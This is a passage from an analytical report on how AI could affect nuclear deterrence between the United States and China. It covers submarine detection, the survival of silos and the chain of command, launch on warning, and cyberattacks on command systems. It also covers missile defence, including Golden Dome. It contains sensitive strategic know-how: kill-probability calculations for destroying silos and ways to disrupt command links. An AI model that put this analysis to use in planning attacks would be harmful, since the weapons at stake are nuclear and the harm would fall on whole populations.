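| 3 km | 210 | 2,080 |
| 1 km | 625 | 6,250 |

The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, about half of them in the Pacific. Halving the range at which a submarine can be detected doubles the number of searchers needed, so quieting a submarine greatly benefits its owner.

Underwater drones are the obvious way to add searchers, but limited energy restricts how long they can operate. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, or about 12 days. At 19 km/h it would last little more than a day. Even at the slower speed, following one submarine through a 60-day patrol would take at least five drones in relay, and each replacement would have to be nearby when the previous drone ran out of energy.

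Nobody can know in advance where that will be, so the drones would have to cover the whole patrol area. If each can signal to the next over 10 kilometres, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres needs one drone for every 100 square kilometres, or 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and under repair. The number falls with the square of the signalling range, from 400,000 at 5 kilometres to about 11,000 at 30 kilometres, but a longer range needs a louder signal, which is easier for the submarine to hear. Stefanick thinks even a 10-kilometre signal would probably give the drones away.

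This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that drones communicate only by sound. A drone could instead release a radio buoy to call for a replacement by satellite, though it would risk exposing itself each time. Replacements could then wait much farther apart. AI can help drones navigate and coordinate, but it does not increase their battery capacity.

### American submarines

American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific and are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world. They normally travel without escorts because an enemy has so little chance of detecting them. Their planned successors, the Columbia class, should be quieter still. Stefanick considers the boats at sea "essentially invulnerable now".

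Missile submarines are much easier to find near land. Satellites can see a submarine in port or on the surface, and a hostile attack submarine could wait outside the harbour and try to follow it out. The US Navy escorts each missile submarine with a group of armed vessels to the place where it dives. The Navy could also put sensors and drones around its bases, as China is doing around its own.

China's seabed sensors mainly threaten American attack submarines that come close to its coast. China completed a fibre-optic listening array in 2010, and in 2017 state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. It also has sensors near Hainan and near Qingdao, on the Yellow Sea. None of these systems reaches the deep Pacific, where American missile submarines patrol, and Stefanick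 judges that China lacks a strong ability to hunt submarines far from home.

### Chinese submarines

By one estimate, China's first Type 094 missile submarines were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American or Russian ones. The two newest are probably quieter. Chinese sources have claimed that even the early boats were as quiet as American Los Angeles-class attack submarines, but US naval intelligence did not believe this. Still, a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the boats were not loud enough for the US Navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun.

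The Pentagon has described China's missile submarine patrols as "near-continuous" since 2021. Kristensen and colleagues take this to mean that one submarine is at sea some of the time. This fits satellite images, which often show four or five of the six boats at bases and shipyards. On 8 March 2026 they showed all six, with four at the Hainan base and two at the Bohai shipyard. Since May 2025 one boat has also occasionally appeared at an older base near Qingdao, where none had been seen for almost a decade. In July 2026 one of the submarines fired an older type of missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first test at that missile's full range.

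On a normal day, most of China's missile submarines are in port, where an attacker does not need to search for them. A tunnel at the Hainan base can hide submarines, but how well it would protect them is not publicly known. An attacker would have to find only the one boat that might be at sea, and could try to follow it from harbour. Western officials have said privately that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain already try to track Chinese missile submarines, but how often they succeed is secret.

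In a crisis China would probably send more submarines out, and it would have to choose between keeping them in deep water and bringing them within range of the US mainland. The South China Sea has deep water close to the base but is too far from the mainland for the submarines' missiles. Stefanick thinks a range of 10,000 kilometres would be enough, but Seattle is about 10,500 kilometres away. Kristensen and colleagues expect the submarines to sail north, probably to the Bohai, to threaten the American north-west. The trip from Hainan is about 3,300 kilometres through crowded shipping lanes and takes around two weeks at a slow, quiet speed. The Bohai is only 18 metres deep on average, barely enough to cover a hull 13 metres across.

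If the submarines kept to the Bohai and the Yellow Sea, they would have about 440,000 square kilometres to hide in, a seventh of the area in Stefanick's estimate. By the same formula, ten attack submarines would have a 95% chance of finding any one of them within about 27 days.

But the northern seas would also be very dangerous for the American submarines searching them. They would be in shallow water within easy reach of Chinese aircraft, mines and active sonar, and the longer they searched, the more likely China would be to find them. If China detected American submarines at three times the rate that they detected Chinese missile submarines, China would make the first detection three times out of four. The United States would also need its attack submarines to fight a war over Taiwan.

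China could instead send its submarines into the open Pacific, where they would have far more room to hide. To get there, they must pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometres wide. On the Chinese study's figures, covering it against a slow submarine would take between 2 and 25 seabed arrays, depending on conditions. China could jam or attack the sensors during a war.

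### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

Soviet missile submarines were far easier to follow than outside experts realised. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that American intelligence had important success in tracking both submarines and mobile missiles, during the Cold War and after it. They conclude that retaliatory forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed.

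The Soviet Yankee class, which entered service in the late 1960s, is the clearest example of missile submarines being found. American attack submarines followed nearly every Yankee that came within range of the United States, according to an account quoted in the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015). If war had begun, the attack submarines could have sunk the Yankees before they fired. A blog is weak evidence, but Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told interviewers much the same about Soviet missile submarines: "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

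This success depended on the Soviet boats being noisy, on their crews not knowing how often they were followed, and on their patrolling in open seas. Following them became much harder once the Soviet Union had missiles that could reach the United States from its own coast. The later boats could stay in Arctic waters, protected by Soviet aircraft, ships and other submarines, according to a history on the website of the USS Nautilus, a museum submarine. The United States kept trying, and in 1986 it announced that it would hunt them there in a war, but it had 96 attack submarines at the time.

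China's position today only partly resembles the Soviet one. Its submarines are still fairly noisy, but they stay close to home, and Chinese planners know what happened to the Soviet Yankee-class submarines. China could remove most of the remaining vulnerability with a quieter submarine and a missile that can reach the whole United States from the South China Sea. The next class, the Type 096, may provide both, and some experts think it could be as quiet as Russia's newest missile submarines. But it has been delayed, and in 2024 the Pentagon still expected construction to begin "soon".

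### The case for a transparent ocean

Some analysts doubt that the advantage lies with the submarine. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study looking ahead to the 2050s, warned that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans could become transparent as early as the 2030s, as AI links drone ships and sensors into networks that predict where submarines will go. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* envisages AI directing swarms of drones to find and trail missile submarines.

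The best argument for this view is that several poor sensors can be combined into a good one. If a sonar and a magnetic sensor each raise a false alarm once in a thousand checks, for unrelated reasons, both will do so together only once in a million. But if each detects a real submarine half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time, and a good decoy could fool both at once. The sensors also have to be within range of the submarine, so the problem of how many are needed remains.

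As early as 2015, Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* reported a forecast by Bryan Clark, a former submariner, that better sensors and computing would soon make submarines much easier to detect. Eleven years later, Sanchez found no technology that would do more than improve sonar gradually.

That record supports Stefanick's forecast, but his 20-year timeframe is based on engineering continuing at roughly its usual pace. If AI greatly speeds up research, better batteries or small, quiet reactors for drones could arrive much sooner. A submarine's magnetic field would still weaken with the cube of the distance, and someone would still have to build and maintain a network across an ocean. Stefanick expects such a network to be highly visible, which would give the other side time to prepare jammers and decoys.

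Following a few submarines out of port does not require such a network, and it works best if the other side never finds out. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. As with missile trucks, merely suspecting that the submarines can be found could have the same effect. China's leaders know that American submarines once followed Soviet submarines undetected, and they cannot rule out from published studies that the same is happening to their own.

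## Judging whether silos and the chain of command would survive

Silos are impossible to hide, so their missiles stay usable only if the silos can withstand a near miss, the attacker cannot spare enough warheads to hit them all, or the crews fire before the attack lands. Firing in time depends on the nuclear command system, the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and order nuclear use. Missiles on hidden trucks and submarines also depend on this system.

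AI adds little to the direct threat to silos, because accurate American missiles could probably already destroy most of the Chinese missiles still in their silos. AI could matter much more to the warning and command system, where it might cause false alarms, prevent them, or help an attacker break into the networks.

### What it takes to destroy a silo

A silo is a concrete tube with a heavy lid, and a nuclear explosion has to be very close to wreck it. Analysts call the distance within which it does so the lethal radius. They measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half of the warheads land. The chance that a warhead lands close enough is:

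1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

In an invented case, the lethal radius is 200 metres and one missile in ten malfunctions. With a CEP of 200 metres, half the warheads that arrive land within the lethal radius, so one warhead destroys the silo 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. Two warheads on separate missiles both fail 0.55 × 0.55 = about 30% of the time, so at least one destroys the silo about 70% of the time.

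| CEP | One warhead | Two warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 24% | 42% |
| 200 m | 45% | 70% |
| 100 m | 84% | 98% |

Accuracy matters far more than explosive power in destroying a silo. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the warhead's yield, so halving the median miss distance (CEP) helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. To offset that, the defender would have to make the silo roughly eight times as resistant to blast. The first intercontinental missiles often missed by more than a kilometre, while modern American ones typically land within about 100 metres of their targets.

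Better fuzes have also made silos easier to destroy. A warhead with an older fuze explodes at a fixed height, so if its path is slightly too long, it passes over the silo and explodes beyond it. Since 2009 the US Navy has been fitting submarine warheads with a fuze that estimates the error during descent and adjusts the height of the explosion. Many warheads that would have overshot now explode above the silo, close enough to destroy it. The United States can therefore attack silos effectively with submarine missiles, which can arrive in half the time of missiles launched from the American mainland.

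If each warhead has an 84% chance of destroying its target, firing one at each of China's 320 new silos would leave about 50 intact, and firing two at each would leave about 8. Two per silo would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. The silos are too far apart for one explosion to destroy two.

*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives an even lower figure. In its model, only two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles survive a first strike, even if China loads all the new silos and keeps warheads on the missiles. To leave only three of 320 missiles, the attack must destroy more than 99% of them. A fault shared by many warheads, such as a bad batch of fuzes, would push the success rate well below that, and debris from the first explosion at a silo could damage a second warhead aimed at it. But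 even if ten times as many missiles survived, China would have lost about nine-tenths of its silo force.

CSIS also suggests that American cruise missiles could do similar damage, but Kristensen and colleagues consider the new silo fields too far inland for conventional ones to reach. If they are right, the United States could not destroy the silos without using nuclear weapons or sending aircraft deep into China.

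### What the new silos do for China

Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that the build-up is mainly a response to fears that American counterforce and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate. Silos can help even though they are visible, because an attack would use up American warheads on empty silos as well as loaded ones, provided the United States can't tell which hold missiles.

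The Pentagon estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos. An attacker who knew which 100 held missiles would need 200 warheads to aim two at each, but that secrecy would force it to target every silo, which would take 640. Commercial images do not show which silos are loaded, though American spy satellites may have a much better view. Software that compared images from every day of the year could help by picking out the vehicles and routines that go with a loaded silo.

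Some of the silos may not have worked. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left China with silo lids that did not open properly. That April and May, low camouflage structures appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen. Kristensen and colleagues think crews were repairing or replacing the lids. Construction continues at all three silo fields, and they may be some years from full operation.

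China is also building around the silos. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes satellite images of more than 80 pads, along with bunkers and communications sites, spread over thousands of square kilometres of desert. Mobile launchers or air-defence batteries could use the pads. An attacker would have many more places to hit if launchers moved among them, though the launchers would have little cover from radar satellites in open desert.

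### Signs of launch on warning

If a country would lose nearly all its silo-based missiles by waiting for an attack to land, the obvious remedy is to launch them as soon as it is warned. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States adopted a posture of this kind in 1979 because it feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy its Minuteman missiles and command posts. Russia has the same option. The Chinese term for this kind of launch is "early warning counterstrike".

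China has acquired the necessary sensors. The Pentagon believes China had five infrared warning satellites by early 2025, though CSIS counts only three. Gorgoń (2026) reports in *Launch on warning* that China also has at least seven large ground-based radars at six sites, with a range of about 4,000 kilometres.

In a November 2021 exercise, a Chinese launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the crew to fire on the spot. It is unclear from the account whether the unit's missiles were nuclear. The Washington Times (2025) reports that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, and that the Pentagon took this as a sign that China could launch many silo missiles rapidly.

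Experts disagree about whether this evidence shows that China is adopting launch on warning. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that it probably is. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the sensors, alert forces and command arrangements for a rudimentary version but does not appear to have adopted it. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the same equipment would let China disperse and launch quickly in a crisis without any new policy.

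Most likely, China wants the option for a crisis and does not yet use it day to day. Daily use would mean no longer storing warheads separately from missiles, and Xi's purge of Rocket Force commanders makes him less likely to hand warheads to the force in peacetime. Underground sites at the Yumen and Hami fields might hold warheads close to the silos, so they could be mounted faster in a crisis.

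Chinese officials have not settled whether launch on warning fits the no-first-use pledge. A 2013 text from the Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' main research institute, allows a rapid counterstrike once China is certain an enemy has launched nuclear missiles. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said launching on warning would violate the pledge.

### The minutes available

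The Pentagon's 2025 report, summarised by Andrew Erickson (2025), says that China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. No one has published how long China needs to carry out a launch order. A 1975 RAND report released by the National Security Archive (2019) put American Minuteman missiles at high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision. The table assumes China could match that, which is probably generous.

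| Minutes after the American launch | Missile from the United States | Submarine missile from 4,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches a command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 23 | 7 |
| Warheads land | 30 | 14 |
| **Time left to decide** | **19** | **3** |

Three minutes is barely enough time to reach Xi on a secure line. Even the 19 minutes would shrink if Chinese commanders insisted on radar confirmation. Warheads from the United States cover the last 4,000 kilometres in roughly ten minutes, so radar would first detect them around minute 20, again leaving about three minutes. To have more time, China would have to act on satellite warning alone.

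The sequence can also fail before anyone makes a decision. Gorgoń warns that with only three satellites, losing one could blind the whole system. If the warheads are still in storage when the alert arrives, the crews cannot fire nuclear weapons. An attacker might also target the leaders. A study of presidential decision time by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, called this the most worrying threat in terms of time. Launch on warning is therefore a fairly plausible response to an attack from the American mainland but a poor one to an attack from nearby submarines.

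### What happened in 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, an early stage in a series of emergency calls that can end with the president choosing a response. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

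Officers then checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alert ended within minutes. The call never became a missile attack conference, the stage at which commanders coordinate a response. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) cites the defence secretary's memorandum to President Carter about the episode.

The fault was in the computer that combined the data, and the officers could discover this because they could check the sensors directly. The United States still requires two physically different kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. This protects against a fault in either one, as long as the two reports stay separate.

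China probably has no such rule, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026). The paper found that Chinese military researchers favour combining data from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. This can be faster and more accurate than using any one sensor. But if a fault like the one in 1979 corrupted the assessment, commanders who saw nothing else would have no way to check it.

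Chinese researchers know about the danger. Several have studied what makes infrared satellites raise false alarms, and in 2021 an expert argued against automated retaliation in the armed forces' newspaper, citing false alarms from 1980 and 1983. However, a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the main worry was missing a real attack. Richter and Tom admit that they cannot be very confident about China's rules, which are secret and could include a two-sensor rule that no journal has mentioned.

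Launch on warning would save silo missiles only in a real attack, but it exposes both countries to a mistaken launch for as long as the missiles are ready to fire. Crews cannot recall a missile once they launch it, and the Americans who detected it would have no reason to treat it as an accident. A country whose missile trucks and submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether anything explodes. So if AI made China's missile trucks easier to find, China would have to rely more on firing its silo missiles quickly, and a software fault in its warning system would become more dangerous.

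AI could also make false alarms rarer. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer. The benefit depends on commanders using the extra time to check the warning, even though the same software also lets them launch sooner.

### Keeping the chain of command intact

Firing quickly is less important if the command system can survive an attack and send the order afterwards. The American one combines more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. It has to ensure that crews can always carry out a valid order and can never launch without one. These aims conflict because each check added to prevent an unauthorised launch could also block a legitimate one.

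Some command bunkers are up to 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Finding such a bunker doesn't help an attacker much, so better AI makes little difference to its safety. An attacker might still bury the bunker's exits or cut its antennas. According to The Washington Times (2024), China has its own deep bunkers, which a US Air Force study called "dragon lairs", and fibre-optic links.

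The United States also keeps command aircraft, which can stay away from known targets. The E-4B can carry the president or senior commanders, and the E-6B trails a long antenna that transmits to submerged submarines at frequencies low enough to penetrate seawater. American commanders would send a launch order over several of these links at once, as well as by satellite and other radios.

Such redundancy is very effective if the links fail independently. If an attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each of five links, the chance of cutting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so an order would still get through about 41% of the time. But if all five links relied on the same vulnerable component, disabling it could cut them all at once.

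Satellites are the weakest part of the American system. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the large missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is adding many smaller ones, which are harder to destroy as a group. But Hays notes that engineers have not yet settled how to certify a network that combines the two for nuclear use.

China's chain of command depends heavily on a few people. Kristensen and colleagues describe a six-stage alert sequence in which base commanders receive launch authority at the fourth stage but may use it only after a formal order from the Central Military Commission. An attack that killed the commission's members before they gave that order could leave crews with working missiles and no permission to fire. China may have secret arrangements for such an attack, and Cheng considers it unclear how much authority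 China would delegate.

Each British missile submarine is publicly known to carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A captain who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain opens the letter, which may order retaliation. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. Accounts differ on whether it was automatic or left the final decision to officers in a deep bunker. An automatic system could have started a nuclear war over a false reading, with no one to question it. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have an automatic system.

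Delegation makes killing an enemy's leaders much less useful, but it also gives the power to start a nuclear war to people who may have lost contact with their government and may not know what has happened. Britain can limit that risk because its submarines are well hidden, so their captains can take days to check what has happened, while a Chinese silo commander with 14 minutes could not.

### Why hacking is the least certain part

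In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy called cyber operations both the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and the hardest to assess. Outsiders can estimate how far a truck can drive or how quickly sound fades in water, but they have no comparable way to predict the result of a cyberattack, which depends on software flaws that the defender has not yet found. A system might have no flaws that matter, or it might have one that affects the whole system.

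AI systems in 2026 can find and exploit flaws in ordinary computer networks with little human help, so an attacker can search far more code than before. Nuclear command systems are becoming more like ordinary networks. Hays describes how the United States is replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems, which are faster and more flexible but bring new vulnerabilities.

Success against a company is still weak evidence about a nuclear command system. Governments isolate their most sensitive networks from the internet and run different software on redundant links so that a single flaw does not affect them all. But isolation is rarely complete. Shanahan, a retired American general who worked on military AI, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems and that a "staggering" number of other networks feed, or could feed, into them. Each connection is a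 possible weakness that the people responsible may not know about.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws. A repair can help even after an attacker has found the flaw, because an attacker planning a first strike needs it to stay open until a war that may be years away. Routine maintenance could close it without the defender learning that it was there. Keeping secret access for that long also risks discovery, and a government that found an intruder in its launch network during a crisis might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

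The biggest obstacle is that an attacker can't safely test a way of blocking launch orders on the real system. A criminal can try a method on many companies and learn from each failure, but this attacker would have to practise on a copy built from what its spies have learned. AI could help to build a better copy and test thousands of variations of the attack on it, but could not supply facts about the target that nobody has collected. An American president who relied on the copy would risk losing several cities if it was wrong.

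Hacking therefore looks more useful for delaying retaliation than for stopping it altogether. Winter-Levy suggested that it could give an attacker time to find missile trucks and submarines. It would do the most harm to a force that relied on launch on warning, because a 15-minute interruption could keep every missile in its silo until the attacker's warheads arrived. A submarine or a well-hidden truck could still receive its order the next day.

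## Judging what missile defence could stop

A Chinese missile that survives an American first strike, and whose crew receives the order to fire, still has to get past American missile defences. No defence the United States has or could soon build would stop a full Chinese attack of several hundred warheads. But after a first strike, the defences would need to stop only the few missiles it had missed.

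The present American system might well stop a handful of warheads, but would probably fail if they arrived with good decoys. AI could help the defence at several points, though China can counter most of those gains more cheaply than the United States can make them.

### Interception and decoys

A defence can attack an intercontinental missile in any of three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. Their bright exhaust makes the missile easy to detect, but the short burn leaves very little time to reach it. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, the warhead falls back through the atmosphere in less than a minute, so only interceptors near the target can reach it.

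Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system that now protects the continental United States from such missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Infrared satellites detect a launch within about a minute, and radars then track whatever the missile releases. Each interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" 1.4 metres long into space. The kill vehicle then steers itself into a warhead about a metre long, destroying it on impact.

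The hardest part of intercepting a warhead is picking it out from the objects around it. A missile also releases its empty final stage and debris, and an attacker can add decoys such as metal-coated balloons. Space has no air to slow the lighter objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside one balloon and release many empty ones alongside it. The kill vehicle's sensors show every object as a point of light until a few seconds before impact.

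Laura Grego, a physicist who has long studied the system, co-chaired the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). It found that the Pentagon had made little progress in telling warheads from decoys, and that the system would probably perform poorly in a real attack. The study group modelled only North Korean missiles and expected China's to be much harder to stop. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive about the system's performance, but only against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

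### What 44 interceptors could do

The system hit its target in 11 of the 20 tests that the American Physical Society counted between 1999 and early 2025, or 55%. The test conditions favoured the defence. In every successful test, the target was brightly sunlit against a dark background, and any decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. Newer kill vehicles may do better, but the success rate in a real attack would probably be lower than 55%.

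To make up for misses, crews would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each has a 55% chance of hitting and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is:

0.45⁴ = about 4%

Firing four interceptors at each warhead would use up all 44 after 11 warheads. Against a larger attack, the crews would do better to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible across the warheads. The table shows how many warheads would get through on average.

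| Warheads arriving | Four interceptors at each until they run out | All 44 spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | Almost none |
| 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 89 | 76 |

The top row is the relevant one for a first strike, which left China with only two or three intercontinental missiles in CSIS's model. If the United States fired four interceptors at each of five warheads, it would have an 81% chance of stopping them all, which might tempt a president to strike first.

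The 81% depends on the interceptors finding the warheads. If each of the five warheads arrives with 19 convincing decoys, the defence faces 100 objects, as in the bottom row, and about four of the five get through.

How much extra interceptors help also depends on whether their misses are independent. The American Physical Society warns that firing more does not help if they all miss for the same reason, such as a design flaw. If there is a one-in-five chance of a flaw that makes every interceptor miss, there is at least a one-in-five chance that all the warheads in a five-warhead attack get through, however many interceptors are fired. With independent misses and four interceptors fired at each warhead, that chance would be less than one in a million. Twenty tests, only one of which involved firing more than one interceptor at a target, can't rule out a shared flaw.

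The United States could add naval interceptors. In November 2020 a ship near Hawaii used an SM-3 IIA, a missile built to stop shorter-range weapons, to destroy a target with intercontinental range. The conditions were very favourable, but the ship still had to move to a better position. If 200 of these missiles were added to the 44 existing interceptors and worked equally well, on average fewer than one of the five warheads would get through, even with the decoys. At about $30 million each, the 200 missiles would cost roughly $6 billion. China could respond by adding more decoy balloons to its missiles.

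### Interceptors in orbit

Hitting a missile in its boost phase avoids the decoy problem, because the missile has not yet released any decoys. China's new silo fields are too far inland for interceptors on ships to reach the missiles in time, so the United States would have to keep interceptors in orbit. These would circle the Earth in low orbit, so nearly all of them would be out of range at any given moment.

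Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many that would take. They assume that a solid-fuel Chinese missile burns for 190 seconds. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres a second and sets off 30 seconds after the launch can reach:

4 × (190 − 30) = 640 kilometres

The United States would need about 27,300 interceptors in orbit to have one within reach of each of the 110 missiles at Hami if China fired them all together. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. The interceptors would cost about $118 billion to build and launch, and another $24 billion a year to replace as they fell out of orbit. Those estimates assume $1.3 million per interceptor, which Lair and colleagues consider unrealistically low. The design also includes no spare interceptors in case one misses.

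A first strike would change this calculation, because the number of interceptors needed is proportional to the number of missiles launched together. By the same model, five missiles from one field would require only about 1,240 interceptors. The American Physical Society's method gives higher estimates, partly because it allows for the time an interceptor takes to accelerate. For five North Korean solid-fuel missiles, which burn for about 170 seconds, it implies about 8,000 interceptors, even if they fire almost automatically.

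Launching the missiles one at a time would make the defender's task easier still. The satellites' motion brings new interceptors into range within about 200 seconds, so about 1,600 interceptors could engage any number of missiles in turn if the launches were far enough apart. A country whose command system had just been attacked might struggle to fire its surviving missiles together. Space-based interceptors could therefore seriously weaken an uncoordinated retaliation, even if a full Chinese salvo would easily overwhelm them.

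China could counter the interceptors fairly cheaply by building missiles with a shorter burn time. In the model of Lair and colleagues, cutting the burn time from 190 to 100 seconds raises the number of interceptors needed for each missile from about 250 to about 1,400. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a faster-burning missile would need to be only 5% heavier. China would have to design and build these missiles, but it would have time to do so, because the United States would need at least a decade to build its interceptors.

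### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

Donald Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome in January 2025. The order called for interceptors in space and a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by countries as powerful as Russia and China.

The first stage is much more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that this stage would connect existing defences by 2028. It would be meant to stop an attack by a smaller state such as North Korea or a surprise attack on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

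Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would broadly do what the order asked. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that about $720 billion of that would pay for 7,800 interceptor satellites, at $22 million each, and their replacements. The two totals cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design, but as of August the Pentagon had refused to brief the budget office on it.

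The space-based interceptors are still at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported that the programme had committed 90% of its funding by August. Trump asked Congress for another $18 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Senate majority leader now thinks this money is unlikely to come through.

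The new interceptors meant to replace those in Alaska are also late. The Pentagon plans to deploy 21, but motor problems have delayed the project by 18 months, according to Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. For the next year or two, a president considering a first strike would therefore have to rely on roughly the defences that existed before Golden Dome.

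Supporters reply that earlier failures are a poor guide. Obering (2026), in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, argues that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s. He is right about launch costs, which have fallen enough to make networks of thousands of satellites practical. But cheaper launches don't help a kill vehicle recognise a decoy balloon or give an interceptor more time to reach a fast-burning missile.

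### Why China and Russia object

In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called Golden Dome deeply destabilising. They said it rejected the link between offensive and defensive weapons, meaning that a country with missile defences could strike first with less fear of retaliation. Later that month, China's foreign ministry said the plan would turn space into a battlefield and start an arms race there.

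Both governments have an interest in making American defences look dangerous, and both have missile defence programmes. But the numbers support their main complaint. The American Physical Society notes that if the navy's interceptors were added to those in Alaska and California, the United States would have far more interceptors than China could expect to have missiles left after a first strike.

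Chinese planners also cannot rely on American assurances that the system is meant for North Korea. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept American and Soviet defences small from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack that American defences should be able to stop. New weapons take a decade or more to build and must then work for at least another, so China has to plan for the defences of the 2040s. Its build-up may be an overreaction to the existing 44 unreliable interceptors, but it is more reasonable if China expects to face several hundred better ones.

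### What AI could improve

AI could help most with discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys. A heavy warhead and a light balloon may wobble differently or cool at different rates, and software that combined radar and infrared data over many minutes might detect these differences. Current kill vehicles have only a limited ability to receive data from other sensors in flight, but the new interceptor should be better at this.

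The software would have little data to learn from. As of 2021, none of the system's tests had included complex countermeasures, and each test costs $200–300 million. American sensors can observe decoys that China tests in flight, but China could test warhead-enclosing balloons on the ground, out of the sensors' view. If every balloon looks and behaves the same from the outside, the sensors receive no information that distinguishes the one containing the warhead, so even better software could not identify it.

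Faster decisions would help space-based interceptors more predictably. In the model of Lair and colleagues, cutting the delay before release from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the number of interceptors needed against Hami from about 33,000 to 23,000. The first large Golden Dome tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). But a 15-second delay would leave no real time for a person to decide. The system might attack a peaceful space launch, and China could use cheap unarmed rockets to make it waste interceptors.

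AI might also make interceptors cheaper by speeding up their design and manufacture. Those now in Alaska and California cost about $70 million each, and their replacements will cost more than $500 million, so there is plenty of room for savings. A much larger supply would matter, as the example of the 200 naval missiles shows, but it would have to grow faster than China's supply of warheads and balloons.

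### What a damaged force could still do

Many published proposals for defeating a missile defence assume that the side firing the missiles still has its forces intact. China could disable interceptor satellites with lasers or anti-satellite missiles, but an American first strike might destroy those weapons too. China could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere to blind the radars. A one-megaton explosion at 400 kilometres would disturb a region more than 400 kilometres wide. Doing this would use one of perhaps five surviving warheads, but the other four might then get through.

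Countermeasures carried on the missile are more dependable, because every missile that survives a first strike still has them. They include decoys, fast-burning engines and warheads that manoeuvre. The Pentagon has reported that China is developing decoys, radar jammers and manoeuvring warheads to get past missile defences.

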